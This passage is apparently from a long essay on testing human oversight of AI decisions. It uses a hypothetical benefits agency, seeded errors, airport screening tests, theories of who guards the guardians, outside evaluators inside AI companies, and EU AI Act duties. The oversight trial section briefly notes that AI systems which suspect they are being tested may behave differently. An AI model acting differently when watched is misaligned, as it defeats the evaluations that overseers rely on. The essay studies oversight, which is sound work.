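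The next step is to describe the arrangement under test, for which Gaube and colleagues offer a template. It has an entry for each part of their task and oversight layers and for each step of the overseers' work. The agency would fill in the oversight entries once for each level, from real-time to compliance. For its caseworkers, the entries might lead to these tests:

| Part of the template | Entry for caseworkers | What the agency could test |
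|---|---|---|
| AI system | Recommends approval or refusal, and sometimes counts wages twice | How many double-counted wages caseworkers catch |
| Oversight tools | A screen shows the payslip beside the bank statement | The hit rate with and without this screen |
| Authority | Caseworkers can override without a supervisor's consent | Whether each override changes the letter the claimant receives |
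| Organisation | Each caseworker reviews 35 files a day | The hit rate at the end of a full day |
| Intervention | Caseworkers report repeated faults to the analyst | How long the analyst takes to respond |

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They found that it clarified who was responsible for what and revealed risks that people might have overlooked. They did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors, so a completed template describes oversight but is not yet evidence that it works.

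### AI alone, human alone, and both together

For the trial itself, the agency could use closed claims whose correct outcomes experts have established. It would randomly assign caseworkers to decide them either unaided or with the AI's recommendation, under the normal quota and with the normal share of errors. The AI would also decide every claim by itself, although systems that suspect they are being tested may complicate this. The results for 10,000 claims might look like this:

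| Who decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 900 |
| AI alone | 500 |
| AI with caseworkers' review | 580 |

The agency could truthfully announce that introducing the AI had cut errors by more than a third, and the arrangement would meet Green's condition that the algorithm improve human decisions. But the AI alone would have made 80 fewer errors, so the caseworkers' review would not reduce errors. A trial can't detect this problem unless it also tests the AI alone.

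The result would not by itself justify removing the caseworkers. They might do better with a higher threshold for overriding, and claimants may have reasons other than accuracy for wanting a person to consider their case. But the agency could no longer say that the caseworkers were there to make decisions more accurate.

To compare the AI alone with the reviewed AI, the experts need to settle only the files in which a caseworker overrode the AI, because the decision in every other file is the same with or without review. At the rates used earlier, they would need to settle 680 files instead of 10,000 to see whether more than half of the overrides are right.

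### Measuring oversight in daily use

The software, the quota and the caseworkers' habits may all change after a trial, so the agency has to keep measuring how caseworkers perform. One way is to seed errors. An auditor copies an old claim, changes the personal details, adds a known mistake such as a second record of the same wages, and puts the file in a caseworker's queue with a wrong recommendation based on that mistake. The computer system must block the resulting decision so that no real person receives it. Adding 100 such files to 10,000 real ones would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 5% to about 6%, so caseworkers would have little reason to behave differently. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

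Seeded errors test only whether caseworkers catch the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of. To find other kinds, the agency needs blind second review. Another caseworker decides a random sample of real claims without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision, and a senior panel settles any disagreements. The sample should include both confirmed and overridden recommendations, and both refusals and approvals. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager carefully considers the successful candidate but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. Checking only successful applications would miss that rejection.

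Second reviewers miss errors too. In the running example, about 2% of confirmed recommendations are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about 11 errors that the first reviewers missed. A second reviewer who caught 60% of them would find six or seven, and the first review would look better than it was. The auditor can estimate how many errors second reviewers miss by giving them some files with known answers, then correct for it. The correction will still be too small if first and second reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

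### What airports have learned

Airport security has long used seeded errors. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb in X-ray images of baggage, so many airports use *threat image projection*, software that inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into the images. This keeps screeners alert, gives them feedback and measures their hit rate, the share of inserted threats they detect. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

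For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate the realism of 600 of these images. The airport's average hit rate was 88%. After correcting for the extra missed images in their sample, the researchers estimated from the ratings that 34% of the images were unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

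Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the rate useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected images also do better on a certification test. The benefits agency should expect the same problem. If every seeded file contains a crude double payment, caseworkers may catch 88% of them but a much smaller share of subtle errors. The auditor could ask some caseworkers to guess which files in a mixed batch are fake, and redesign the seeded files if the caseworkers guess well.

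It is just as important to keep tests secret from the people being tested. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff at each airport normally ran the tests. In the 2015 fiscal year, the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners performed worse than the local results had indicated. Officials said the early findings seemed to confirm their suspicion that the local tests had not stayed secret. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after the TSA briefed airport directors and extended the contractor's work.

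GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports reported no data from projected images in the 2013 fiscal year. Some had switched the software off because it was incompatible with new machines. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had sent its results, and it did not track whether airports acted on recommendations from the covert tests. A benefits agency could make the same mistakes, so an outsider should run at least some of the tests, and someone should check that every office is still reporting.

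### How many seeded errors are enough?

If caseworkers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, their hit rate in the test is 60%, but their true hit rate may be different because another 100 errors would have produced a different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a *95% interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. With n seeded errors and an observed hit rate p, a standard formula for its ends is

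(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 60 out of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. Catching 240 out of 400 would narrow it to between 55% and 65%, so halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many seeded errors.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If caseworkers really missed 5% of errors, they would still have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60 seeded errors. A test with no misses in 60 therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 5%. The highest miss rate that a perfect score can't rule out is roughly three divided by the number of seeded errors. At the agency, a 5% miss rate would mean 25 missed errors in every 10,000 recommendations.

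Whether the uncertainty matters depends on how often caseworkers overturn correct recommendations. With 5% of recommendations wrong, the break-even condition requires the hit rate to be more than 19 times the false override rate:

| False override rate | Hit rate needed | Verdict if the true hit rate is between 50% and 69% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | Review reduces errors |
| 3% | 57% | Unclear |
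| 4% | 76% | Review adds errors |

The agency also has to estimate the false override rate, which usually needs a larger sample. If caseworkers overturned six out of 200 correct recommendations, the observed rate would be 3%, but the interval would run from 1.4% to 6.4%, which is wide enough to be consistent with every verdict in the table. Over 10,000 cases, caseworkers would create between about 130 and 610 errors. The uncertainty about the hit rate has a smaller effect, with between about 155 and 250 errors missed. An agency that spent its whole testing budget on seeded errors would therefore learn nothing about the false override rate, which is the larger source of uncertainty.

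With 60 overrides in 2,000 correct recommendations, the range for the false override rate narrows to 2.3–3.8%. The best estimate is then 485 wrong decisions with review and 500 without it. The plausible range runs from about 100 fewer errors with review to 70 more, so the test still can't show whether review helps. In such cases, whether the oversight can continue depends on who has the burden of proof. Green's proposal puts that burden on the agency, which has not shown that its oversight works. If critics had to prove that the oversight fails, it could continue on the same data.

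The size of the initial trial matters for the same reason. In a trial of 1,000 files, about 30 of 68 overrides would be right, which gives an interval of 33% to 56% and so includes the 50% needed to break even. In a trial of 10,000 files, 300 of 680 would be right, and the interval would be 40% to 48%, which is low enough to conclude that review adds errors.

These intervals assume that each result is independent. If ten caseworkers each see ten seeded errors, one who is exhausted may miss most of theirs, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. It is also unfair to judge individuals on small samples, because a caseworker who catches three out of five seeded errors could have a true hit rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. An earlier GAO report, also called *Aviation Security*, warned against using covert tests as the only measure of a screener's or an airport's performance.

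### Evidence that is easier to collect

Most organisations already have evidence that is easier to collect, such as the number of overrides. But that number doesn't show how many of the overturned recommendations were wrong. If the agency's caseworkers chose their 680 overrides at random, they would fix about 34 errors instead of 300 and create about 646 instead of 380. A low count is also ambiguous, as it was in Poland's job centres.

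Override records are still useful for deciding where to investigate. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes advice from the UK regulator to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition keeps a careful caseworker from being flagged just for agreeing with a batch of outputs that happened to be correct.

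Training certificates are weak evidence that oversight works. They show that people attended a course, and Green notes that training does not eliminate automation bias. Overseers' confidence is no better as evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

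Checklists have a similar weakness. Langer and colleagues' example items include whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, and whether a stop button exists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes checks that an operator can take control at any time and that the organisation has documented its oversight. An agency could satisfy all of these items even if its caseworkers caught no errors.

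A checklist is more useful for finding failures. If caseworkers have no way to override the AI, the agency doesn't need an experiment to know that their review can't correct its decisions. Checklists can also prompt retesting. For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks how a developer will reassess oversight when the model, the data or the interface changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. For high-stakes decisions such as refusing benefits, an agency should run the experiment even if the checklist finds no problems, because the checklist doesn't show whether anyone catches the errors.

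### What to publish and what to keep secret

Counts out of 100 are easier for claimants to follow than rates and intervals, so the agency could put the main findings in a short notice:

> Last year an outside auditor hid 100 wrong refusals among our files. Our caseworkers stopped 60 and missed 40. A repeat of the test could give a somewhat different result, so we estimate that they stop between 50 and 69 in every 100 errors like these. Real errors may be harder to spot. Caseworkers also overturned about 3 in every 100 correct recommendations. We can't yet tell whether their checks reduce the total number of mistakes. If you think your refusal is wrong, you can ask us to look at it again, free of charge.

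A longer report for advisers, journalists and researchers should state the pass mark and when the agency set it, who ran the test, which version of the software they tested, and the results for each type of claim, with the number of files behind each figure. If caseworkers caught eight out of 20 seeded errors in claims with irregular incomes, the hit rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 61%, which is too wide to rank those claims against other types. If the arrangement failed, the report should explain what the agency changed and when it will test again.

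The agency should keep the seeded files secret while they are in use, along with the dates they enter the queue and any pattern that would help caseworkers recognise them. It can release examples once the auditor has retired them, so that outsiders can judge whether they were realistic. It should also withhold claimants' personal details and individual caseworkers' scores. Details of the wrong *approvals* that caseworkers tend to miss could help people commit fraud, but the agency can publish the overall rate. An independent auditor should have access to everything.

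Airports keep far more secret. The US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) restrict disclosure of screeners' test scores, performance data from screening systems and the projected threat images. GAO's testimony also left out the target score. An attacker could exploit a published weakness at a checkpoint. The benefits agency has little reason to hide its hit rate for refusals, because a claimant who learns that caseworkers miss 40% of wrong refusals can only use the information to ask for another review. Even under the airport rules, GAO could tell the public that local tests had probably overstated screeners' performance.

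## Who oversees the overseers, and where do the checks stop?

An auditor with access to everything at the benefits agency, including the seeded files, knows far more than any claimant can verify. The auditor tests the caseworkers, but claimants have to trust the auditor's account of the results. If a regulator inspects the auditor, claimants have to trust the regulator's account instead.

*The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) is the classic account of this problem. It deals with people who depend on an *agent*, someone who acts for them, but who can't choose, instruct or watch that agent themselves. Depositors depend on a bank in this way, and claimants on caseworkers. They rely instead on what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust, such as rules, licensing bodies, inspectors and insurers. She describes these guardians as institutionalising distrust, ten years before Sztompka's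 essay on democracy.

But guardians are agents too, and trusting an auditor is risky for the same reasons as trusting the caseworker. An auditor usually knows more than the people who rely on the audit, has discretion over what to report, and works out of their sight. Shapiro asks who guards the guardians, and answers that trust does.

### How each kind of guardian fails

When nobody can specify a good decision in advance, people write rules about how to reach one. The rules require agents to avoid conflicts of interest, disclose what they know and follow the basic procedures of their trade. Organisations support these rules by separating functions, rotating staff and duplicating some tasks. But an agent can follow every procedure and still do bad work. If the log requires a caseworker to open the payslip and the bank statement, the caseworker can comply without reading either. Tighter rules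 also remove the discretion that made the agent useful.

Licences, examinations and background checks are meant to keep untrustworthy people out. They depend on predictions about future conduct, which Shapiro doubts anyone can make accurately. Some swindlers also seek out inspection because a certificate helps them sell, and they hope the inspector will be incompetent or corrupt.

The inspectors and auditors who watch people in positions of trust can take bribes, come to share the outlook of those they inspect, or hope for a job with them. Auditors paid by the organisations they audit also risk losing income if they report problems. An accounting firm may earn half or more of its revenue from one client, so an honest but unfavourable report could ruin it. Firms may also lower their standards to compete for clients.

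Some watchdogs avoid depending on the organisation they watch by working for the people at risk. Shapiro mentions a bond-rating firm that charged investors, when the usual practice was to charge the companies issuing the bonds. But these watchdogs rarely get inside the organisation and have to infer what happens there. Watchdogs therefore tend to lack either independence or good access.

Insurance pays people when the other guardians have failed. It may make agents careless because someone else covers the loss, although insurers also inspect their customers and insist on safeguards. Insurers can fail too. Shapiro describes frauds in which swindlers tell investors that an insurer with an official-looking logo will cover their losses. The insurer is a shell company with no assets, and the swindlers often run it themselves.

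This is why an extra layer can make people less safe. If refusal letters are marked "independently audited", claimants may stop keeping their own records, and a bad audit then does more damage than no audit. Shapiro acknowledges that layers can also protect people when one guardian fails. Many of her examples come from news reports about American finance in the 1980s, so they show how guardians fail but not how often. She also asks, without answering, why people so rarely take the opportunities for abuse that she describes.

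### When checking damages the work

Even honest checks can do harm. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher O'Neill (2002) argued that the wrong kinds of accountability were harming British public services. Police had to prepare cases so elaborately that they prepared fewer of them. Doctors spent time on records that they could have spent listening to patients. Schools had reason to choose exam boards that set easier papers. These professionals were supposed to answer to the public, but they actually answered to regulators and funders, who judged them by whatever was easy to measure.

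The same could happen at the benefits agency. If the auditor asks for three minutes of notes on top of each 12-minute review, a caseworker can finish only 28 files a day instead of 35. If the manager keeps the target at 35, the caseworker has nine minutes left to review each file and may catch fewer errors, even though the reviews are better documented.

O'Neill borrows the term "audit explosion" from the accounting scholar Michael Power, who argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that audits often examine an organisation's own control systems rather than the work itself. Organisations learn to produce records that auditors can check, and the audit reassures people whether or not the work has improved. An auditor could confirm that the benefits agency has an oversight policy, a training log and an override form without reopening a single file. Realistic seeded errors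 test the work directly, so it is harder to pass that test with good records alone.

O'Neill proposes judging the new accountability by whether it restores trust, its stated aim, and observes that reports of mistrust had grown. Yet she also argues that polls are poor evidence of whether people trust anyone. Her argument therefore works against officials who promised that audits would increase public trust, but it doesn't show that services got worse. The perverse incentives she describes are a better reason for concern, although her lectures don't measure their effects.

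She would keep accountability, but in a form she calls *intelligent accountability*, which leaves professionals some room to govern themselves and asks them to explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge. The public also needs to be able to trace a particular claim to its source and question it, and a huge volume of published data may not help with this. In her view, a claimant would gain more from the name of someone who can explain the agency's hit rate than from another hundred pages of statistics.

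O'Neill thinks there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians, however good the checks are. People who have a guarantee or a proof don't need trust. But guarantees are always incomplete, so at some point people have to trust without a complete one.

That doesn't tell anyone how many checks to set up first. Suppose the agency's auditor has a one-in-five chance each year of missing or hiding a serious fault that costs claimants £1 million. The expected loss is £200,000 a year. An ombudsman who would notice half of these failures would save claimants an average of £100,000 a year, and so would be worth having at a cost of £60,000 a year. Another body that noticed half of what the ombudsman missed would save only £50,000 a year, so it would not be worth having at the same cost.

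The checks would stop there, with a 10% chance each year of a serious fault that nobody notices. Claimants would have to accept that risk, and they have some reason to, because removing it would cost more than it saved. But claimants bear the loss, while the agency may pay for the checks, so the agency will usually want to stop sooner, and someone else should decide where the checks end. Sztompka's advice to keep severe powers in reserve also helps, since a check that seldom disrupts the work is cheaper to maintain.

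### Guardians in a circle

If each guardian answers only to the one above, the guardian at the top answers to nobody. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, proposes arranging guardians in a circle, where each holds all the others accountable. The circle can include audit offices, ombudsmen, courts, ministers, industry bodies and non-governmental organisations. Members first try to settle problems by discussion and bring in more people when that fails.

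Suppose five bodies help oversee the agency's AI. A chain of command has four checking relationships and leaves the top body unchecked. A full circle, in which each body checks the other four, has 20. That is a lot of work, and Braithwaite concedes that poorer countries often can't afford enough capable guardians. He gives NGOs an important role partly because businesses can capture or corrupt state regulators.

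Each member needs enough autonomy that the others can't dominate it, and enough capacity to check them. In practice, each needs its own sources of information. An ombudsman who only reads the auditor's reports will miss whatever the auditor hides, and the chance of an unnoticed fault stays at 20%. An ombudsman who hears complaints directly might halve that chance to 10%. A claimants' charity with its own collection of refusal letters might halve it again, to 5%, as long as the charity and the ombudsman don't tend to overlook the same faults.

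The outside bodies that ended the profiling scheme in Poland's job centres formed something like a circle of oversight, although nobody had planned for them to work together. None of them relied on the ministry's own account of the scheme.

Even with a circle, claimants have to trust that the members don't all share a blind spot or a funder. If one ministry sets the budget of all five bodies, the 20 relationships may be worth little.

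### When reputation is enough

A different reply is that checking can stop at a guardian whose reputation gives them enough reason to be honest. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with villages in rural Japan that shared forests. Every household was tempted to take too much, and nobody could watch them all, so the villages hired "detectives" to patrol the forest and fine offenders. Detectives could have taken bribes, but keeping them honest was easier than policing every household, because a dishonest detective was likely to be noticed and lose a valuable reputation.

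In the mathematical model, long-lived *actors* repeatedly meet strangers who must decide whether to trust them. A stranger's trust gives the actor a gain r. The actor can then cheat, or keep faith at a cost c. Keeping faith brings only a better reputation. Let s be the chance that others see what the actor did, and q the chance that the actor meets a stranger in the next round. Actors differ in patience, δ, which is the value they now place on one unit of gain in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1. If strangers trust nobody without a good record, an actor keeps faith when

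δ × s × q × r ≥ c

The paper's simulations set s at 0.25, q at 0.5 and r at 2, so the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.25. If staying honest lowers an actor's payoff by 0.3, even the most patient actor cheats.

The institution can make it worthwhile to keep faith with strangers. In rounds without a stranger, actors can contribute to the institution at a cost of 0.1, a third of the cost of keeping faith, and others see what they do 75% of the time. Strangers also trust actors with a record of contributing, so contributing is worthwhile for anyone with a δ above about 0.15. In the paper's efficient case, the institution turns each unit it receives into three units of monitoring and fines. If four in five actors contribute, the chance that others see how an actor treats a stranger rises from 25% to 65%, and cheats pay a fine of 0.12. Keeping faith is then worthwhile for anyone with a δ above about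 0.3, whereas without the institution it was worthwhile for nobody.

The institution's efficiency matters a great deal. If it produced only a third of a unit for each unit it received, δ would have to be about 0.98 or higher, even with the same number of contributors. Almost nobody would honor the trust placed in them, so strangers could no longer use a record of contributing to judge whom to trust, and actors would lose their reason to contribute.

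The result depends on several assumptions. Contributing must require less sacrifice than keeping faith and be easier to see. Enough people must care about their future reputation, and contributors must be likely enough to keep faith to be worth trusting. Lie-Panis and colleagues also leave out differences in power and people who subvert the institution for their own benefit. Actors in the model can fail the institution only by not contributing. An auditor who sells a false report does something worse, and the story of the detectives goes further than the model because the equations don't show that reputation would prevent this.

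Lie-Panis extends the argument to aviation in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, an essay for general readers. Supervisors check mechanics, airlines' safety departments check supervisors, national authorities audit airlines, and elected officials answer for the authorities. At each higher level there are fewer people to watch, and their actions are more visible. Lie-Panis accepts that these checks only amplify a willingness to cooperate that already exists.

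An auditor is easier to watch than hundreds of caseworkers, but the auditor's mistakes may be no easier to spot. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas a report that hides a fault looks just like a report on a sound agency. Reputation and competition between auditors help only if the people who choose the auditors are harmed by bad audits. Somebody must also repeat the auditor's work from time to time and publish any differences in the results.

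### Outsiders inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies have models that the public can't use, and much of what outsiders know about the risks comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on each of them to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and the processes used to train them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the step at once.

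Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, had started to receive such access. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that to be independent they should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators can see material that Anthropic won't publish because competitors or malicious users could exploit it.

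METR's work at Anthropic already included a study of how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that the models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

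Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

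The right to disclose redactions stops a company from quietly turning a critical report into a favourable one. But readers still can't judge the missing evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

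In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

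These criticisms are good evidence that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic, but the arrangement is less reassuring because Anthropic chose its own assessor. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic for income the way an accounting firm depends on one large client. But METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and companies give it access and free use of their models. It could hardly do such assessments without access, and a company that disliked the results could decline to invite it back.

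*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the November findings, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them; similar ties might require an accountant to decline an audit.

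METR's published criticism addresses part of this, but not the point about authority. METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything about it. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight requires some power to intervene, so somebody else has to act on what METR finds. METR also depends on employees answering its questions frankly, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made people at other companies more cautious.

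The public can check only part of the November result. METR's published estimate, based on test scores, put recent progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The case for faster progress depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

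Auditors also need a standard to audit against. The kosher inspectors in Shapiro's paper check butchers against established religious rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no comparable standard exists for the risk of losing control of AI, because there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that the evidence should be public, since standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgments they can't examine.

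Full publication would conflict with Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full report. A second reader who had such powers and whom Anthropic had not chosen could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, and report the answer without publishing the evidence. That would be a small version of Braithwaite's circle, as long as the second reader had the expertise to disagree with METR.

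Illinois has instead made outside assessment compulsory. It is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This has an advantage over any voluntary arrangement, because a developer that dislikes one year's findings will still need an audit the next year. But a duty to have an audit doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. If developers can choose, pay and replace their auditors, those auditors will face the same pressure as Shapiro's accountants. It would help if a regulator appointed the auditor, or if a developer had to explain publicly why it had dismissed one. Outsiders would also need to see what the auditor tested and found, because a certificate alone would give them nothing to check.

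## How much of this does the law require?

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo outside audits, but an organisation that merely uses AI to make decisions about people faces different rules. If the benefits agency is in the EU, the AI Act requires human oversight of its high-risk systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without a human, and liability law determines who pays for harm.

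Trust in overseers is justified if they are competent and have sound incentives and real authority, if there is evidence that they catch errors, if people can contest decisions, and if the public can find out how well the oversight works. The table compares these conditions with EU law as it will stand once the high-risk duties apply. "Secured" means someone has a definite duty that an authority or court can enforce. "Named" means the law mentions the condition but sets no standard for it.

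| Condition | What EU law provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Overseers need the "necessary" competence and training, with no test or pass mark | Named |
| Sound incentives | No rule on quotas, blame or overseers' independence | Omitted |
| Real authority | Overseers must be able to reverse outputs and stop the system | Secured |
| Evidence | Logs and documentation, but no express duty to measure how many errors overseers catch | Omitted |
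| Contestability | A right to an explanation and to complain, with appeals mostly left to other law | Partly secured |
| Public information | Notice that AI is in use and a register of public bodies' systems, but no results of oversight | Secured for the use of AI, omitted for the quality of oversight |

### What developers and deployers must do

The AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. The developer can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to set up.

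*Article 26* (European Commission) requires the agency, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights even when staff use it as instructed, the agency must suspend the system and inform the developer and the regulator.

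Neither article limits the manager's quota. "Necessary support" might include enough time to open the file, but an agency that expects 50 reviews a day can't tell from the text whether it is breaking the law. The organisations' incentives are also weak in places. Outside biometrics, developers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act generally assess their own compliance. The Act allows large fines, but each member state decides how far they apply to public authorities such as the agency.

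No provision of the Act expressly requires deployers to carry out oversight. *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), an article in a Polish legal newsletter, points out that Article 26, read literally, specifies who should carry out oversight but not whether anyone must. The newsletter article rejects this reading because deployers must follow the developer's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Some deployers must also explain how they will implement oversight when they assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. This argument is convincing, but the Act could have stated the duty directly.

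The Act's strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. But this requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where people most need it. When police search recorded footage, they still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, so at least one person must be involved, but not necessarily two.

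### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone both articles without changing their wording. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits and hiring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where equivalent product rules can replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14.

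Systems already in use may have much longer to comply. If the agency's system is in service before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the agency and the developer have until 2 August 2030. That deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities. A bank could keep an unchanged credit-scoring system indefinitely without meeting the new duties, and its developer could go on selling the same model. Most software changes often, so when an existing system must comply will often depend on what counts as a significant change.

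The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations used to have to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but must now take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the "necessary competence", so the change matters more for other staff.

A developer can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that its system poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that people may rely too heavily even on a system meant only to support them, and that no authority reviews the developer's conclusion before the system goes on sale. The developer must still register the system, but since the Omnibus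 it no longer has to summarise its reasons in the register. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the agency's system would probably remain high-risk.

### A duty to make people aware

Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's history to explain why it names only this one. It doesn't mention the opposite tendency, to ignore good advice from an algorithm, which the Joint Research Centre found among hiring and lending professionals.

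The duty falls on the developer, but the deployer controls many causes of automation bias. The developer designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the agency using the system decides how many files a caseworker reviews and what training they get. Even if the developer put a clear warning on every recommendation, the agency could set a quota that leaves no time to act on it. Laux and Ruschemeier would read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must deal with the causes they control. That reading is plausible, but courts can't settle the question until the duties apply.

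Awareness is also hard to prove because it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some developers to treat notification as enough to meet the duty. They argue that it isn't, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether a warning works without assessing it. On their reading, if automation bias occurs, a regulator could use it as evidence that the developer failed in its duty.

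A single wrong decision will rarely show that bias occurred. A careful caseworker with the 60% hit rate used earlier still misses four errors in ten. Such a caseworker has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing ten errors in a row, but even ten misses in a row wouldn't show that the AI's recommendations were to blame. To show that, somebody would have to compare the results with those of similar caseworkers who decided the same files without a recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier think such experiments will usually be too slow and expensive for a legal case, which leaves expert testimony. An expert might, for example, look for signs of inattention in the time stamps.

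The duty could also encourage too many overrides. A developer that wants to avoid blame for automation bias could design the system to make overseers doubt its output. Needless overrides would then harm the deployer and the people subject to the decisions.

### The missing standard

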